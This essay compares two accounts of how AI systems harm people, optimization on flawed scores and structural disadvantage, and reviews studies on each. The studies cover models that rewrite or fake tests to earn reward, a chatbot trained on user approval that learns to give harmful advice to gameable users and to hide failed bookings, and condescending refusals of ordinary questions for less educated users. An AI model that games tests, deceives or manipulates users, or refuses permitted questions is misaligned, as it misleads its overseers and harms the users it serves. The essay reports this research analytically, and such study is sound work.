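Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 100,000 from a disadvantaged group, and 20,000 users approve of a harmful answer. If these 20,000 are spread evenly across the user base, 2% of the disadvantaged group and 2% of everyone else are at risk. If half of them belong to the disadvantaged group, the risk is 10% in that group and about 1.1% among everyone else. The ratio is then nine to one, compared with three to one in the benefits model, so the disadvantage argument might well put the harmful answer that users approve of first.

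Limited evidence suggests that people who come to harm while using chatbots are a mixed group. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. About 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, while 45% described what seemed to be a first one. The accounts described 47 people as employed and six as unemployed.

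People with a long history of mental illness often have trouble with employers and health services, so many of them would count as structurally disadvantaged. Someone who first becomes ill while using a chatbot may have had a secure job and good medical care. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of users' own reports but only 9% of reports by other people. These shares are uncertain because the people who wrote to the support group chose to do so and nobody verified their accounts. The reports also can't show that training on approval caused the harm.

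Other figures measure vulnerability in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.35 million people, based on the 900 million weekly users that Morrin and colleagues report. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 Claude conversations, and the potential for harm was generally greater where users were more vulnerable. A transcript may show that someone is in crisis, but it will seldom show whether unjust institutions contributed to the crisis. To find out whether the two arguments apply to the same users, a company would have to ask about income, housing and access to care, which raises privacy problems.

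### Whether severity settles the order

A simpler policy would be to deal with the worst harms first and ignore both arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by scope and severity, from individual harms to threats to civilization, to decide which need attention now. Under the United Nations principles, companies that can't deal with every harm at once should likewise begin with the most severe and those that couldn't be remedied later.

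Each of the four invented failures does the same amount of harm to its victim, so severity alone can't rank them. Multiplying severity by frequency does, but someone first has to choose which frequency to use. At today's rates, the benefits model comes first and the exploit last. To use the rates after training, a developer has to predict what the search will amplify, which is the subject of the optimization argument. Neither calculation accounts for whether the same people are harmed each time.

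Measuring severity also involves moral choices. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes an index of how harm concentrates at different levels of severity, and one way to assign the levels is to rank the groups affected. Its sample ranking puts the general public at the top, vulnerable groups two places lower and artists at the bottom. This ranking is only an illustration, and users of the index can change it. Two people who rank the groups differently could therefore disagree about which harms are most severe, even if they start from the same incidents.

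Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and how hard it is to remedy. The last criterion covers part of the disadvantage argument, because people without savings find it harder to recover from a wrongful refusal of benefits. None of the three criteria covers how harms are distributed across groups, but under the principles, companies should also pay special attention to marginalized people when they look for harms and when they check whether a remedy has worked.

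Experts' priorities don't follow severity exactly either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 20th by severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Part of the difference may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their main worries from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that their severity scale leaves out some things experts care about. They doubt that each level is equally severe across different kinds of harm. The top level includes both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule, though some people would consider the second far worse.

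A large enough difference in severity should still override other considerations. If the rare exploit gave people working instructions for a weapon that could kill a million people, almost everyone would deal with it before the benefits model. Supporters of the disadvantage argument could agree, since the dead would include many of the people they want to protect.

### Protective optimization technologies

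Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa (2018), in *POTs*, tried to bring both concerns into one account. They wrote about services that constantly measure their users and adjust themselves to improve some number, such as profit or travel time. The harms they list include reward hacking and damaging side effects, which alignment researchers study, as well as errors that fall unfairly on some people. They attribute all of these harms to optimizing an inadequate objective.

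Their main example is Waze, an app that finds drivers the fastest route. When a highway is busy, Waze sends drivers through nearby residential streets, which become noisier and more dangerous for residents who may never have used the app. Its objective includes drivers' travel time but not the effects on residents, so the app treats quiet streets as unused road. An audit that compared how well Waze served different groups of drivers could find no unfairness.

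Gürses and colleagues didn't expect companies to fix such problems, because companies often gain from leaving them alone. A *protective optimization technology*, or POT, is a tool that lets the people affected act from outside the company. Its designers first define a measure of benefit for everyone the service affects, including people who don't use it, and find out who does badly by it. They then look for the changes to the service's inputs that require the fewest resources and would improve outcomes for those people while the service is still optimized for its original objective. Some Uber drivers already did something similar without a special tool when they all switched off their apps at once, so that the company's software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares.

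A longer version of the paper, from 2020, studies Leonia, a town in New Jersey near a bridge into New York. The researchers modeled its streets as a network of 661 road segments and assumed that Waze diverts drivers through the town whenever that is quicker than the highway. With no changes, this happens once highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. A program then chose which streets to slow down, for instance with speed bumps or stop signs. If each chosen street could take up to 25% longer to drive along, Waze would not divert drivers until highway traffic slowed to 26 miles per hour. If each could take up to 75% longer, that threshold would drop to 19 miles per hour. The residents' own journeys would also take longer, and the drivers might go through the next town instead.

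Their other case is a simulated bank that uses a model to approve loans. Volunteers take out carefully chosen loans and repay them, so that the model, once retrained on the new data, treats people with little money in their accounts more favourably. Ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals in that group by nine, but also led the bank to approve more people who would not repay. The researchers acknowledge that easier credit can leave poor people worse off in the long run.

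The loan method wouldn't work on the invented benefits model because nobody is retraining it, so applicants could only change what they submit. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) develops that approach for systems already in use. Affected users pool a limited number of queries, build a rough copy of the system and use it to find changes to their inputs that will get better results. A POT would be less useful against the rare exploit, which outsiders would probably not notice until training had made it common.

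People can also use POTs for harmful purposes. Gürses and colleagues warn that if several groups use them against one another, the groups with the most knowledge and money will probably win. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a later study of collective action by users, notes that groups may have conflicting goals and may make existing harms worse.

The idea only partly succeeds in accounting for both concerns. It explains well how optimization can hurt people whom the objective leaves out, but it defines the disadvantaged as those who do badly on the chosen measure of benefit. A rich suburb and a poor one with the same traffic would therefore have the same claim, although the disadvantage argument would treat them differently. Deciding which losses are unjust requires a separate judgement about how people came to be in their position.

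### Whether one argument contains the other

One could go further than Gürses and colleagues and argue that structural disadvantage is only the result of a badly chosen objective. If the score a company optimizes leaves out a group's welfare, optimization may sacrifice that welfare. On this view, the company only needs to add that welfare to the objective or require a minimum level of service. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, note that designers often treat fairness as a constraint, a condition that any solution has to meet.

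However, some unjust disadvantages involve no optimizer. Suppose an official requires everyone who claims a benefit to give a permanent address. The rule shuts out homeless people, but nobody compared thousands of options or maximized a score to produce it. Disadvantage can also remain when an optimizer treats everyone alike. One example in the longer paper on POTs is a version of Uber that rewards all drivers equally regardless of race or sex but still pays them very little.

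Saying that these objectives are also wrong, because a correct one would include justice, makes the claim true but empty. Writing such an objective would first require deciding which inequalities are unjust, which is the question the disadvantage argument is meant to answer. Laufer and colleagues also observe that an optimization model starts with a decision-maker who has a set of options. The model doesn't address whether that decision-maker ought to be in charge, which is what people dispute when they object that a company never consulted them.

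The opposite shortcut is to treat optimization failures as one more structural injustice, in which a few companies take risks with powerful systems and everyone else lives with the results. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a similar mismatch, rating users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks but giving developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks.

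This describes many cases well, but a flawed score can also hurt the company that wrote it. Suppose a company rewards its coding agent for passing tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The company bears the loss, even though it has money, lawyers and full control of the agent. Deleting the tests would earn the agent the same reward even in a perfectly just society.

LaCroix distinguishes three problems: a system's objective may be faulty, people's interests may conflict over whom the system serves, and people may be unable to see what it is doing. Reducing one problem does not necessarily reduce the others, but each can make the others worse.

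Predictive policing is LaCroix's main example. Software that sends police to places with many past arrests uses arrests as a proxy for crime. More patrols lead to more arrests, which then make the same neighbourhoods look more dangerous. A better measure of crime would weaken that loop, but it wouldn't give residents any say in how the police treat them. Giving them a say might lead the city to drop the software, but if the city kept it, the arrest data would still be misleading.

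## Experiments that train models on a flawed score

The argument from optimization pressure predicts that if researchers train a model on a score with a known flaw, answers that exploit the flaw will become common, even if the model almost never gave them before. To test this, researchers need to measure both the flawed score, which they use for training, and a better check on whether the model did what people wanted, which they keep out of the training.

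Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2022. They optimized a language model's answers against a reward model and tracked an independent measure of quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes the familiar result, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality first improves and then falls. Researchers call this pattern *overoptimization*. Gans's three answers show the same pattern.

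Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a reason for the fall. At first, a high score usually goes with real quality. But strong optimization leads the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator's scores are least reliable for those answers. They also call reward hacking an inevitable result of reducing complicated human aims to a simple score. Recent experiments don't support so strong a claim, because some models trained on a flawed score never exploited it.

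### An arithmetic game with editable tests

To measure reward hacking exactly, researchers need a task where real success is easy to check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can make 64 as (3 + 5) × 8. The model receives two code files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with a test that checks the answer. The model can rewrite both files, and it gets a reward if the test passes.

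The model can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier number, such as 16, or replace the test with one that always passes. Khalifa and colleagues measured how often the model cheated by comparing each answer with the original puzzle.

The researchers trained eight publicly available models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the loophole was available to them throughout.

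Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preparatory step, training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one. The stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept only the solutions that passed the test, as developers usually do, but the cheats passed too. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples were cheats.

After this preparation, the models still hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama3.1-8B went through the same steps, but its rate stayed near zero. Some of the models that started cheating had been solving puzzles correctly and stopped doing so.

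The examples also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples always changed the target.

The habit carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the models could see up to three tests and the rest were hidden. Khalifa and colleagues measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated, for instance by copying the expected outputs into the program. This share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a related model built for coding. An AI model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so these figures are less exact than those for the arithmetic game.

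### How rare a failure can be

The argument from optimization pressure also covers failures far rarer than a cheat that makes up 1.2% of the examples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small model on mathematics problems with another AI model as the judge. Some judges mark nonsense answers as correct, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers knew of 14 kinds of nonsense that might work. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses (about one in 9,200) fell into any of these kinds.

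A full training run involved 76,800 responses, so at that rate about eight would be exploits, which is too few for an exploit to take over. In runs where one did take over, it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards first. When Lyu and colleagues ran the training without first making exploits more common, none took over.

They then mixed exploits into the example answers the model learned from before reinforcement learning. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3% to 4% of the examples. An exploit now took over in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, but in none of the 12 runs on easy ones.

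The difference probably comes from how the algorithm assigns credit. It draws eight answers to the same problem and strengthens each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted one gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). At 20% acceptance, typical of the hard problems, the weight is about 1.9. At 65%, typical of the easy ones, it is about 0.7. A cheat therefore counts for much more when honest answers usually fail. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap.)

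A low base rate did protect this model for as long as the training lasted. At one exploit in 9,200 responses, 234 exploits would take more than two million responses. The real number would be somewhat lower, since each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. Two million responses would be a lot for one small experiment but not for the field. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva generated more than 19 million in 325 training runs for *SimHack*.

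Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems. In one version, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not show the function. A model could cheat by writing its own run_tests() that approved anything. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half the answers were cheats. Drawing more answers per problem or putting easy problems first could make this happen earlier. The researchers suggest that the easy-first order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the cheats.

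Another version of their experiment is more directly relevant to base rates. The model could see a few of the tests, and two kinds of bad program passed them. Ordinary faulty programs were fairly common at first. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate during training. One of them returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid and 0 for almost every other size. Ranking the two failures by their frequency before training would have put them in the wrong order.

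How common the cheats are at the start can affect how soon a model comes to cheat or how often it ends up cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time with all three sets, though it reached that rate later when the set contained fewer cheats. Another ended up cheating about 19% of the time with the 5% set and roughly half the time with the other two.

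Even a weak search can do harm if the overrated answer is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a calculation with five possible answers, in which the score most overrates the most frequent one. An optimizer tightly limited in how it could change the probabilities still lowered average quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The paper also describes a deployed system whose developers optimized the written instructions without changing the model. One revision raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the AI judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

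Outsiders cannot rerun the training of large commercial models, so the evidence about them is less direct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this comparison as suggestive and warns against pooling such rates across studies, because they depend heavily on the tasks and the software around the model.

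*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) illustrates that warning. The researchers altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. On the altered tests, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of software-repair tasks but only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems. The researchers tested only finished models, so these figures don't measure how much of the cheating came from training.

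### Closing the loophole

In two runs, Lyu and colleagues also wrote a rule that rejected whichever exploit had taken over, then repeated the training from the same starting point. A different exploit took over, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. This fits the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy, except that the researchers predicted the successor by multiplying how often the model produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it, rather than by its resemblance to the banned exploit. The prediction was right in one of the two runs.

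A ban also fails if it covers the wrong thing. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, many patches changed only the visible wording of a reward rule, so the exploits could adapt to them. Exploits from reinforcement learning survived these patches much longer than exploits from a program that only rewrote prompts.

Khalifa and colleagues had more success, partly because cheating in their game always involves altering a file, which a simple program can detect. They tried several fixes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that had cheated most. Every fix brought cheating below 20%, but the effects on honest performance were very different.

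| Fix | Effect on correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Remove the cheats from the examples before training | Rose to about 78%, the best result |
| Reduce the reward whenever the model alters a file to cheat | Kept improving throughout training |
| Tell the model to cheat during training, then drop that instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Tell the model not to change the tests | Settled near 40% |
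| Tell it so more strictly | Fell to zero |

Removing the cheats worked best because the model never learned the habit that reinforcement learning would have amplified. But this method requires someone to check every example against the real goal, and a developer who could always do that would have little need for a flawed score. Reducing the reward requires only a detector, and larger reductions worked better. It also lowered cheating on the ordinary programming problems from 38% to 15%. Both fixes address the cause described in the optimization argument, since removing the cheats makes cheating harder to find and reducing the reward makes it earn less reward.

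Developers can also delay cheating without closing the loopholes in the score. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose the order of a model's training problems. With the chosen orderings, the model could train nearly twice as long (96.6% longer on average) before cheating took over than with four ordinary orderings.

The success of a fix on a finished model is a poor guide to whether it will work during training. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on finished models, hiding the test files reduced successful cheating almost to zero but made models worse at the ordinary tasks. Read-only access avoided that loss and stopped models from editing tests, but they could still write programs that recognized a particular test and gave it a special answer. Letting a model stop and report that a task was faulty cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks but did much less for Claude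 Opus 4.1. Strict instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on a simpler set, but the same kind of instruction ruined honest performance when Khalifa and colleagues used it during training.

### A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up clicks

In all these experiments, the score comes from a test or an automated judge, so cheating deceives whoever runs the training. When the score comes from users, a chatbot can raise it by harming them. Williams and colleagues studied this case and found that the harm affected a small minority of users, which makes their results relevant to both arguments.

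The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot that behaved well in nearly all of their conversations, and put it in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, theft or drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking went through, or discourage the user from making it |
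| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if the users had clicked thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had clicked thumbs down. An algorithm adjusted the chatbot to reply more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second. The researchers then collected new conversations with the adjusted chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

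This procedure relies on random variation in the chatbot's replies rather than a search for harmful answers, and the best-rated behaviour often conflicted directly with the safety training. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Training Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model, also made harmful behaviour much more common.

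At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth to being told that gambling is fine. They therefore divided the therapy users into gameable ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

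Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat them differently from the others, and Williams and colleagues saw little sign that this effect weakened as the gameable share shrank.

One comparison shows how selective a chatbot became when it was trained with 10% gameable users. A restaurant owner has been off methamphetamine for three days. He can hardly stay awake at work, fears losing his job and wonders about taking a little to get through the week. When the notes on him described him as relying too much on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot told him he needed a small dose and should feel no guilt. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for staying clean and disputed his belief that he needed the drug. The notes were otherwise identical.

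The word "gullible" may have revealed which users were gameable. To test this, Williams and colleagues made half the users gameable and replaced the personality traits with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned faster than before. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made it more careful.

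In another version, the two types of user began with identical messages and the chatbot had no notes, so it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Targeting can therefore also hurt people who would never have rewarded the harmful answer.

### Filters and benchmarks that missed the harm

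Williams and colleagues expected that they could prevent most of this, but mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users never found out that the tool had failed. The filter seldom recognized the steering as deceptive, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users could not see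 the error and that hiding it would be deceptive.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognized most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. Filtering conversations one at a time misses this, because a reply can be acceptable on its own and still make the chatbot more harmful when training rewards many like it.

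Standard tests did not reveal the change either. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples to the training made some chatbots score better on these tests without making them much safer for the users at risk.

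If the chatbot harms 2% of users, a random sample of 100 real conversations has about an 87% chance of including at least one harmed user. The benchmarks missed the harm because their questions didn't come from real conversations and contained none of the cues that triggered it. The researchers conclude that developers should inspect conversations like those in training. Outside evaluators usually can't do that because they don't have the data.

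### Whom the training targeted

Williams and colleagues used simulated users throughout and chose settings in which they expected trouble. In three of the four settings, the model they were training also rated the replies. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers describe these features as unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, so their results don't measure how often it does.

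Their main defence is that the argument needs only a few real users who reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. But a model usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas a chatbot that learns from its own users can adapt to each of them.

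*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested manipulation on real people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. These experiments can show whether a model can manipulate people, but they don't train it on the participants' approval. A full test of the 2024 result would have to let a chatbot learn from real users in conversations about drugs or gambling, which would be hard to justify ethically.

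A more important limit for the argument from structural disadvantage is that Williams and colleagues defined the gameable minority by personality, not social position. Their published examples of gameable users include a pharmacist and an IT manager. The restaurant owner had been homeless at times and had lost custody of his children, but both versions of his notes included these facts, and only one version got the harmful answer. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to target a minority, but it provides no evidence that the minority would be structurally disadvantaged.

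In the favourite-colour experiment, the chatbot used whatever feature went along with approval, and in real life that feature might be poor English or a remark about being unable to afford a therapist. Membership of a social group would rarely be enough by itself to trigger harmful answers. If a harmful answer again gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anybody else, giving it to everyone in a group raises the total score only if more than half of them are gameable, and few social groups are likely to come close to that.

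Membership could still determine whether the harmful answer gains points on average if the model also has another cue. Suppose the chatbot with a million users has 100,000 in a disadvantaged group, and that 10,000 people inside the group and 10,000 outside it are gameable. Suppose also that 80% of gameable users make a certain kind of remark, such as asking for permission, and 4% of other users do. Inside the group, 8,000 gameable users and 3,600 others make the remark, so 69% of them are gameable and the harmful answer gains points on average. Outside the group, 8,000 gameable users and 35,600 others make it, so only 18% are gameable and the harmful answer loses points.

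If the chatbot can infer group membership from people's writing, training will favour giving the harmful answer to members who make the remark and a harmless one to everyone else who makes it. The 3,600 members who are not gameable would then get dangerous advice that outsiders with the same personality would not get for making the same remark.

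## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

Researchers can choose both the flawed score and the users in an experiment, but they usually see only the inputs and outputs of a deployed system. One study of an American hospital is an exception, because the researchers had an algorithm's predictions, the data behind them and records of how sick the patients were.

### Cost in place of need

Many American hospitals run programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health problems. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that gave each patient a risk score. The hospital studied automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its program, and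 asked doctors to consider it for their patients above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much they would cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers then simulated a correction. According to NIHCM, a health care foundation, they swapped patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

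An audit that compared only selection rates could have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and a larger share of those selected, so the algorithm would have appeared to favour them. They should have been over-represented by much more, because they had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

Black patients' care cost only 12% more per year than white patients' care, even though Black patients had 58% more conditions. They made nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients but fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap in spending to unequal access to care. Even equal spending did not mean equal need. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of the money for Black patients went to care such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes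 or high blood pressure.

The case supports both arguments. The developers had trained the algorithm on cost as a proxy for need, and the hospital selected the patients who scored highest, as the argument from optimization pressure describes. But that argument doesn't explain why the errors disadvantaged Black patients. With equal access to care, cost would still have been an imperfect measure of need, since some serious illnesses are cheap to treat, but its errors would have been much less likely to fall on one race.

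Selection can also magnify an existing inequality. Suppose two groups are equally sick and spending is normally distributed in each, but average spending on the second group is half a standard deviation lower. A spending cut-off that admits the top 50% of the first group admits 31% of the second. One that admits the top 3% of the first group admits only 0.9% of the second, and one that admits the top 0.1% admits less than 0.02%. The first group's admission rate goes from 1.6 times the second's to 3.5 times and then six times, although the difference in average spending stays the same.

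Further training would have affected the algorithm differently from a chatbot trained on approval. As the algorithm got better at predicting cost, its predictions would have moved closer to actual spending, so its bias would have levelled off at roughly the size of the inequality in spending. No patient or program was looking for ways to raise the score, and the failure was never rare.

Developers could have found the problem in advance in either of two ways. They might have asked, as a security expert would, what besides good health could keep a patient's medical costs low. One answer is that the patient can't get care. Concern about structural disadvantage would have led them to the problem more directly, by prompting them to compare the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

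PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the researchers cut the algorithm's bias by 84% by retraining it on patients' biological data. The original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and the new version missed fewer than 8,000. Better scores could get more Black patients into the program, but they would not make it easier for everyone else to see a doctor.

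### Prejudice that feedback training left in place

Language models can disadvantage a group that nobody has mentioned. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English without telling them anyone's race. They measured how likely each model was to continue a sentence about the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". Some of the tweets were translations of one another, so they differed only in dialect.

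Researchers compared the adjectives that language models linked to African American English with those in surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' adjectives were more negative than those in any of the surveys. But when the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, most of the models gave more positive adjectives than people had in any of the surveys.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. This association could affect real decisions, but the figures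 don't measure how often an employer or a court has relied on such an association.

Hofmann and colleagues also examined whether training on human feedback had caused or removed the prejudice. They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without such feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
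|---|---|---|
| Overt (the question names African Americans) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (the question only quotes the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the strength of the covert ones rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.187. The gap between the two more than doubled. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues write that models with feedback training show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't support that claim. The rise was not statistically significant, and the two models may have differed in ways other than the feedback.

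Hofmann and colleagues think models learn this prejudice from their training text, which includes parodies of Black speech. Developers recognize open racism and filter it out, but the subtler kind gets through. The way people rate answers may make this worse. A rater can mark down an answer that insults Black people. But if a model suggests that someone become a cook, a rater who sees only that answer can't tell that the model would have suggested a professor's job if the same person had written in standard English.

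Optimization probably did not create this prejudice, because the score did not account for it and training left it roughly unchanged. Structural disadvantage is a much better reason to look for it, since speakers of this dialect already face discrimination from landlords, employers and courts. A developer who tested only for overt racism would have concluded that feedback training was solving the problem.

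### Worse answers for some users

In tests with invented users, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found lower accuracy for people with little education or limited English. They also found that some disadvantages compound. In one experiment, they wrote nearly identical descriptions of users from the United States and Iran, changing the level of education. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly without a description. With the descriptions, its accuracy was as follows.

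| | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Less educated | 91.7% | 69.3% |

Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated one. Comparing only the educated users in this experiment would have shown no disadvantage for Iranians. In another experiment, with descriptions based on real doctoral students, Claude's accuracy was 92.9% for an Iranian man and 91.3% for an Iranian woman, both significantly below its accuracy without a description.

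The other models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4 showed no significant differences when the descriptions were nearly identical except for education. Llama 3, a much smaller model, did worse on the science questions with any of the four descriptions than with none, and it was less accurate for the educated American (67%) than for the educated Iranian (77%). Some of its errors may therefore have come from having a description in the prompt at all. On the test of common misconceptions, Llama 3 did better for the less educated Iranian than with no description.

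Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude sometimes answered in a parody of broken English. It refused to tell one less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, saying the question was unrelated to the user's interests, which included fishing and old cars. It gave the other users the correct answer.

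The researchers suggest that feedback training might discourage a model from answering people it could misinform. If so, an attempt to prevent one harm would have caused another, and optimization would be part of the explanation. They did not test this. A direct test would compare the same model before and after feedback training, using the same questions and descriptions.

### From older models to current ones

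Companies have replaced these models several times. The newest one in Hofmann and colleagues' study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their results in 2024. Both studies show that such gaps can occur in widely used models, but their figures can't be used to estimate the size of any gap in the models most people use at the end of 2026.

The 2026 audit by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens is better evidence that poor English still leads to worse answers. But it covered only models with publicly available weights, so the leading commercial models may do better or worse.

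Governments have also compared languages. In 2025 the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). AISI, the British institute in the network, reports that safeguards were slightly stronger in English, where agents passed about 40% of the tests. The data set was small, and a pass rate of 40% suggests that the agents were unsafe in every language. The tests measured whether agents behaved safely, not whether people with limited English get good answers.

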